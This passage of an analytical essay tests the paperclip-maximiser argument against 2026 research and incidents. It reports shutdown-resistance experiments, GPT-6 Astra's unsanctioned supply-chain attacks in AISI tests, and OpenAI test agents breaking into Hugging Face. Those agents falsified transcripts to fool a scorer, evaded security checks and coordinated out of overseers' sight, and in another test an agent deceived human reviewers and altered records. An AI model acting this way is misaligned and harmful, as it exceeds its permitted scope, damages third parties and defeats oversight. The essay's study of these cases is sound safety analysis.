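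The experiments also tested only imminent threats. Anthropic notes that a model might act well in advance against somebody who posed no immediate danger to it. The experiments couldn't have caught a patient maximiser like the one that waits five years for better odds, because it would leave the executive alone and keep handling e-mails if blackmail seemed likely to fail.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, tested shutdown more directly. Models worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems in some situations, and may be difficult to eliminate.

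Critics object that the instructions were ambiguous. The model has questions to answer and learns that fetching the next one will shut it down. It may disable the shutdown script because it thinks its user wants the answers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* doesn't regard the results as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. It adds that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

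This objection is only partly reassuring. Omohundro's chess robot didn't value its own life either, and resisted being switched off because it had a game to win. A model that disables a script to finish its questions is doing something similar on a very small scale. But a helpful model would stop if clearly told that shutting down mattered more than finishing, whereas the robot would keep looking for a way to win.

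*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Some leading AI systems already resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some future leading systems will probably do so in some situations.
3. Without substantial intervention, some of them will probably do so when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

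Palisade's test gives some support to the claim about existing systems and makes the general claim about future ones more plausible. But the paperclip story depends on the claim about catastrophe, and a model resisting interruption during a quiz is poor evidence for that. A system could easily resist interruption during a harmless task and still stop at once if told it was about to kill somebody.

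### Consistent and incoherent error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it gave a different answer nearly every time. If a model's answers about its own shutdown vary this much, it may be misleading to say that it has a goal of surviving. Hägele and colleagues therefore ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

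They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

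Suppose that three controllers should each put 100 clips in a box, and that we check four boxes from each.

| Controller | Clips in the four boxes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 130, 130, 130, 130 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Erratic | 70, 130, 70, 130 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| Improved | 90, 130, 90, 130 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |

The steady controller behaves as though its target were 130. The erratic one is just as far from 100, but nobody could tell what its target was. The improved controller has a smaller error than the steady one but is much less coherent, so a system's accuracy can improve while its coherence falls.

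Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. For programming problems, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed and compared the results with those of code that passes every test.

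The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably less coherent.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer mistakes overall and were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent as smaller models or more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy.

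They also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a simple mathematical optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. So even networks trained to copy a process with a single aim, like the paperclip maximiser's, didn't become perfectly single-minded.

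A survey gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But this may be because people know more about the mixed motives of a famous scientist than about those of a beetle.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, a very capable AI might be more like the crude factory controller than Bostrom's superintelligence. That would count against (b), because the harm from unpredictable accidents depends heavily on the AI's reach and on how quickly people can stop them.

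This conclusion has several limits. Developers can reduce variance by having a model attempt a task many times and combining the results. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the owners of the improved controller averaged 16 independent attempts before filling each box, its variance would fall from 400 to 25. Its total error would fall to 125, only a fifth of it from variance, so most of the remaining error would be consistent. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for real-world actions, because they can't be undone and tried again. But anyone who sells AI agents has a strong commercial reason to find other ways of making them reliable.

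Their tasks also had correct answers, and they don't think the training rewards for those tasks were badly misspecified. They worry that if the objective were badly chosen, a consistent error would dominate as models improved. Pan and colleagues studied such cases and found that larger agents pursued the proxy objective more effectively but strayed further from what the designers intended, so the two studies are compatible.

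A further difficulty is that the measure compares separate attempts with each other. It doesn't show how purposeful the model was within any one of them. Suppose that the right outcome is no attack, which we score as 0, and that a model carries out an attack, scored as 1, in a fraction *p* of its attempts. Its average is *p*, so

bias² = *p*², variance = *p*(1 − *p*), and error-incoherence = 1 − *p*.

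If *p* is 0.01, error-incoherence is 0.99. A model that planned and carried out a brilliant, determined attack once in every hundred attempts would therefore count as 99% incoherent. That is a fair description of the hundred attempts taken together, but the model could still be dangerous, because a takeover would need to succeed only once.

Finally, the commercial models in the study date from 2025. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence. A trend that one model shows across questions of different lengths may not hold across generations of models.

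### Whether powerful AI has to have one goal

In a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that confident predictions of disaster mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He wrote that one of the argument's hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal and pursue it by cleanly working out the best means. He said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex. He thought people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy stories about how these systems behave turn out to be wrong.

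Amodei accepted that AI could come to seek power, and he offered what he considered a more moderate and robust account of how it might. His criticism is more about how likely anyone is to build something like a paperclip maximiser than about what one would do.

A critic replied that the behaviour of current models proves little, because they are not yet very powerful. On this view, the danger comes more from which plans work in the world than from the machine's psychology. Many of the plans that would produce more paperclips involve taking control from people, so any sufficiently good search for effective plans will find them. If developers build an AI that doesn't seek power, it will be less effective than it could be, and somebody else will be able to build a stronger one that does.

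One of Amodei's defenders answered with the example of an AI that writes software. It might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise the chance of finishing a program, but it would just write the program, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code would exist. People are often like this too, and can find no flaw in an argument for seizing power yet have no wish to do it.

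The defender seems right that capability alone doesn't force an AI to act on every incentive it can see. The critic's point about competition is harder to dismiss. Developers will have a reason to train more agents that pursue a result by any available means if those agents win more contracts than agents with good habits. But owners don't usually want such an agent, since they would be liable for the damage it caused. Whether competition favours single-mindedness therefore depends on how often people notice the damage and who pays for it.

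*The Hot Mess of AI* found that models became less coherent on longer tasks, which gives Amodei some support. There is also some support for his critic in BioBlue, where models began with several objectives and ended up with one. Neither study tested models on anything like the long, profitable tasks where competition would have an effect.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, compared models of different ability to find out whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, during a security test, would launch supply-chain attacks on software it had no permission to touch. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own.

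*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran each starting scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. No real system was at risk, because AISI used a tool in which a second AI, mostly Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the surroundings. The second AI could also go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of what followed.

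GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

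These attacks required planning across different domains and predicting how people would react, so they are closer to the behaviour in (a) than anything in Pan and colleagues' simulations. Astra also attacked more consistently than Sol. By the formula above, its error-incoherence is about 0.71, compared with 0.94 for Sol.

But Astra didn't behave like an agent that cared only about its task. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A simple explanation is that Astra gave some weight to permission, though not enough. A paperclip maximiser might also ask permission if it expected a yes, but this is a more complicated explanation of what Astra did.

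AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Astra might have been bolder because it believed nobody could get hurt, or more careful because it believed somebody was watching. AISI also drew on what had gone wrong in earlier incidents to design the test, so the 29.2% is the rate in situations chosen because they might produce an attack. It would be a mistake to expect a similar rate in everyday use.

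The three figures may not form a curve that rises with capability, even though the models differ greatly in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) described a test in which AISI told models to break into a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the start easier than AISI intended, but neither explains why Sol failed.

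This gap complicates the September result, because a model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack:

chance of a completed attack = chance of trying × chance of succeeding after trying.

If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of those attempts and Sol in 21%, the results would almost exactly match the published figures, even though both models were equally inclined to try. AISI found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, but it could be a large part of it. The reason hardly matters for expected harm, because anyone who gives a model access to a network is exposed to both its inclinations and its skill.

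The models also had different training, and other comparisons favour Astra. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, gives some of the figures. In a simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. One of Astra's flags was for altering a script to get round a safeguard. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings tested, but says this doesn't establish that it will reliably stay within its scope everywhere.

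OpenAI has an interest in the result, and its flags cover many kinds of misconduct that AISI wasn't looking for, but both sets of results could easily be correct. A newer model might break rules less often in ordinary work but attack more effectively in the rare situations when it does break them. Its behaviour would then be better on average but more dangerous at its worst, and a company that only counted flags would miss this. Socket notes that Astra received fewer flags in total but was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

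Astra may also be better at hiding what it does. OpenAI found that models in Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, though mostly in tests where OpenAI had told them to try.

Earlier results from AISI don't show a steady rise in rule-breaking either. In cyber tests reported by The Decoder, all five models tried to cheat, by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibited. Among OpenAI's models, the rates were 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for Sol. Among Anthropic's, they were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs, so chance alone could shift it by a percentage point or two, and may explain the differences between OpenAI's three models.

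Judging by their titles, none of AISI's publications up to 26 October 2026 repeats the Astra test. Even a successful repeat with the same three models would not show whether differences in their behaviour came from training or ability. A better experiment would use models of several sizes with the same training, as Hägele and colleagues did with Qwen3, and would count failed attacks separately from completed ones. OpenAI could run this experiment on smaller versions of Astra, but outsiders can test only the models OpenAI chooses to give them.

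## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

AISI's supply-chain attacks took place inside a simulation. Two months earlier, between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. The agents were capable but far from superintelligent, and nobody had asked them to attack anything outside their test.

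Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety research group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol was one of the two models involved. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the investigators’ report.

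### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and each other.

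Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw in question couldn't yield the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

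OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on Sol, a model of comparable scale. The internal model's training may explain its larger share, but we can't be sure without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

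### What the agents were after

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They kept going because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scorer worked.

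The agents broke into another company to get around that check, which OpenAI had never set up. They could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
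| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting carefully. OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. The two motives overlap, but the investigators' account better fits agents that already had the flags, many of which were sure their task had no legitimate solution.

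OpenAI used a passing score as a proxy for skill at attacking software. These agents could reason about how the scoring worked and who might be checking it, whereas the crude factory controller could only push its counter up.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Nobody had given the internal model a goal of breaking into companies, but training had sometimes rewarded it for going beyond what it was allowed to do. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. In May, another agent couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. During one training run for the internal model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

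### The damage and how it ended

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level control of some of its systems, saw limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and a customer's application at a third. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face initially found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, its users' datasets or the software it distributes. The harm was serious for Hugging Face but recoverable.

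The attack lost most of its strength by accident at about 1.30 on the morning of 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the eleven that had done most to coordinate it. The investigators don't know why, but think some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The worst of the attack had fallen on a weekend, and Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

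OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity that led it to its own agents until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By then, agents had also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI says this didn't affect customer data.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents, but it missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI investigated, fixed what it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Knight Capital's staff also overlooked automatic warnings, so this kind of carelessness isn't unique to AI companies.

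### Which abilities the agents showed

There is strong evidence that the agents planned. One compared three ways to fool the scorer, split the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, often to agents that then delegated parts of them. Another considered an experiment on the scorer that could help only if the known method failed. Reasoning much as a maximiser would, it put the chance of such a failure below 5% and the risk of ruining its own task at perhaps more than 20%, so it dropped the idea.

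But the plans were often poor. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and only hoped to find something useful there. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period the investigators studied.

The agents were better at coordination. They invented conventions for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing each other's plans, and later added signatures to prove who had sent a message. Some of this was amateurish. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time.

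This is relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that many AI copies would cooperate. Each agent had its own task and score, so in principle they were like maximisers that each care about their own counter, but they shared discoveries freely. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when given a tool for it, and thinks the habit spread to situations without one.

Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others, which is nearly the opposite of self-protection. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, volunteering would lose the agent 0.02 of a pass and gain the others 3 passes between them. An agent would volunteer at once if it counted everybody's passes, but refuse if it counted only its own. The real agents were somewhere in between. One wrote that its gut told it not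 to throw away its remaining budget, but then seems to have decided to keep its promise. Those that volunteered often believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they expected to lose little by it.

The agents protected their work by making backups and handing over notes before their time ran out. This is roughly what Bostrom expects of software that prioritises its goal over the survival of any particular copy. Neither report gives an example of an agent trying to copy its model to an outside machine or to stop OpenAI from shutting it down.

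The agents' attempts at concealment are well documented, and were mostly aimed at automated systems. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts to deceive the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified results, though all of these falsifications were small, obvious tests. The agents also frequently reasoned about evading automatic security checks. They rarely reasoned about evading people, though a few gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. They described all this quite openly in their written reasoning, which OpenAI could read.

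More skilful deception would have been harder to find. The investigators also noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. When they asked about one of the malicious changes, Sol suggested the change might be less worrying because other agents had approved it. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But the investigators found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so either the graders and monitors use other records or OpenAI's statement is too strong.

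It is least clear whether the agents had strategic awareness. They knew they were taking a test, that other copies were running alongside them, and that their own runs would end when they submitted an answer. They knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. They also wanted credentials and infrastructure for general use, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But they seem to have had little interest in the people who could stop them. When Hugging Face began shutting them out, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

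We don't know whether the agents could have thought further ahead but had no reason to. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

The agents were not perfectly single-minded either. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another considered e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but consulted the message board first. A different agent vetoed the e-mail as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had suggested it obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had also found the first way into Hugging Face. Such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

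### Agents that tried to deceive a person

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran two cyber challenges on the live internet in which agents acted against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 122 runs with seven models. The actions came from 10 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and Sol for the other two.

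In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent used a false identity to try to get malicious code into someone else's software project. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agent pressured human reviewers, altered earlier records when they questioned it, and considered returning under another name. This is much better evidence of an agent hiding its actions from people than anything known from the Hugging Face attack. The attempt failed because the project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that none of the attempts succeeded and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

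AISI accepts some of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told them what they must not do online. OpenAI, however, says the test instructions did prohibit Sol's two actions. The instructions may have differed between the two challenges, or banned only some uses of the internet.

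The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. We can't work out from these incidents how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each one.

### What came from ability and what from access

AISI's agents had access to the whole internet from the start. OpenAI's agents started with less access, but broke out of a test that was supposed to be sealed and into another company's systems. Bostrom imagined a boxed superintelligence doing something similar through persuasion, whereas these agents relied on their skill at attacking software, their persistence and their numbers.

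But OpenAI had made this easier by unintentionally setting impossible tasks, giving some agents enough computing time to work for days, leaving them a channel through which they could find each other, and resuming testing after they had misused that channel. None of this made any single agent smarter. However, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so the same model became more dangerous just by having longer to work.

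OpenAI later ran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its commercial products. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and a tendency that is rare in one agent may still appear among tens of thousands. If the figure holds up, though, most of the difference between harmless and harmful runs came from how OpenAI set up the test, since the models were equally capable either way.

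### Warning shot or limited accident

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and fears it might be the last one we get. On this reading, agents did serious harm long before anything like superintelligence existed, and they did it to get a passing score, a goal about as modest as making paperclips.

These agents are a good counterexample to the view that only a superintelligence could be dangerous. They are consistent with claim (a), that a single-minded optimiser is a serious threat only if it has substantial planning and strategic ability, because they were good planners. But they raise a difficulty for claim (b), that less capable optimisers are a lesser concern. The agents kept going because they were wrong about the scorer. If they had been clever enough to discover that nobody was checking, they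 could have submitted their flags and would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face.

The opposite reading is that people contained the attack because the agents had no long-range strategy. The agents acted conspicuously, left their reasoning where OpenAI could read it and had no plan for what to do if they were caught. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it mapped out what it could do. A patient maximiser might have avoided detection and kept the same access.

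Much of this is true, but luck also helped. The main coordinators stopped for reasons nobody has explained, and OpenAI's own systems were still under attack a week later.

The agents may also have been short-sighted because their goals were short-term. An agent that expects its run to end within days gains nothing from staying undetected for a year. In Saklakov's model, foresight alone was enough to turn a cooperative agent into a hostile one. Developers who want AI to manage projects lasting months will have to give it longer-term goals, and agents with the same skills might then be more patient. Researchers could test this by giving the internal model a long-running goal in a simulation, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, and even OpenAI's researchers can't use it.
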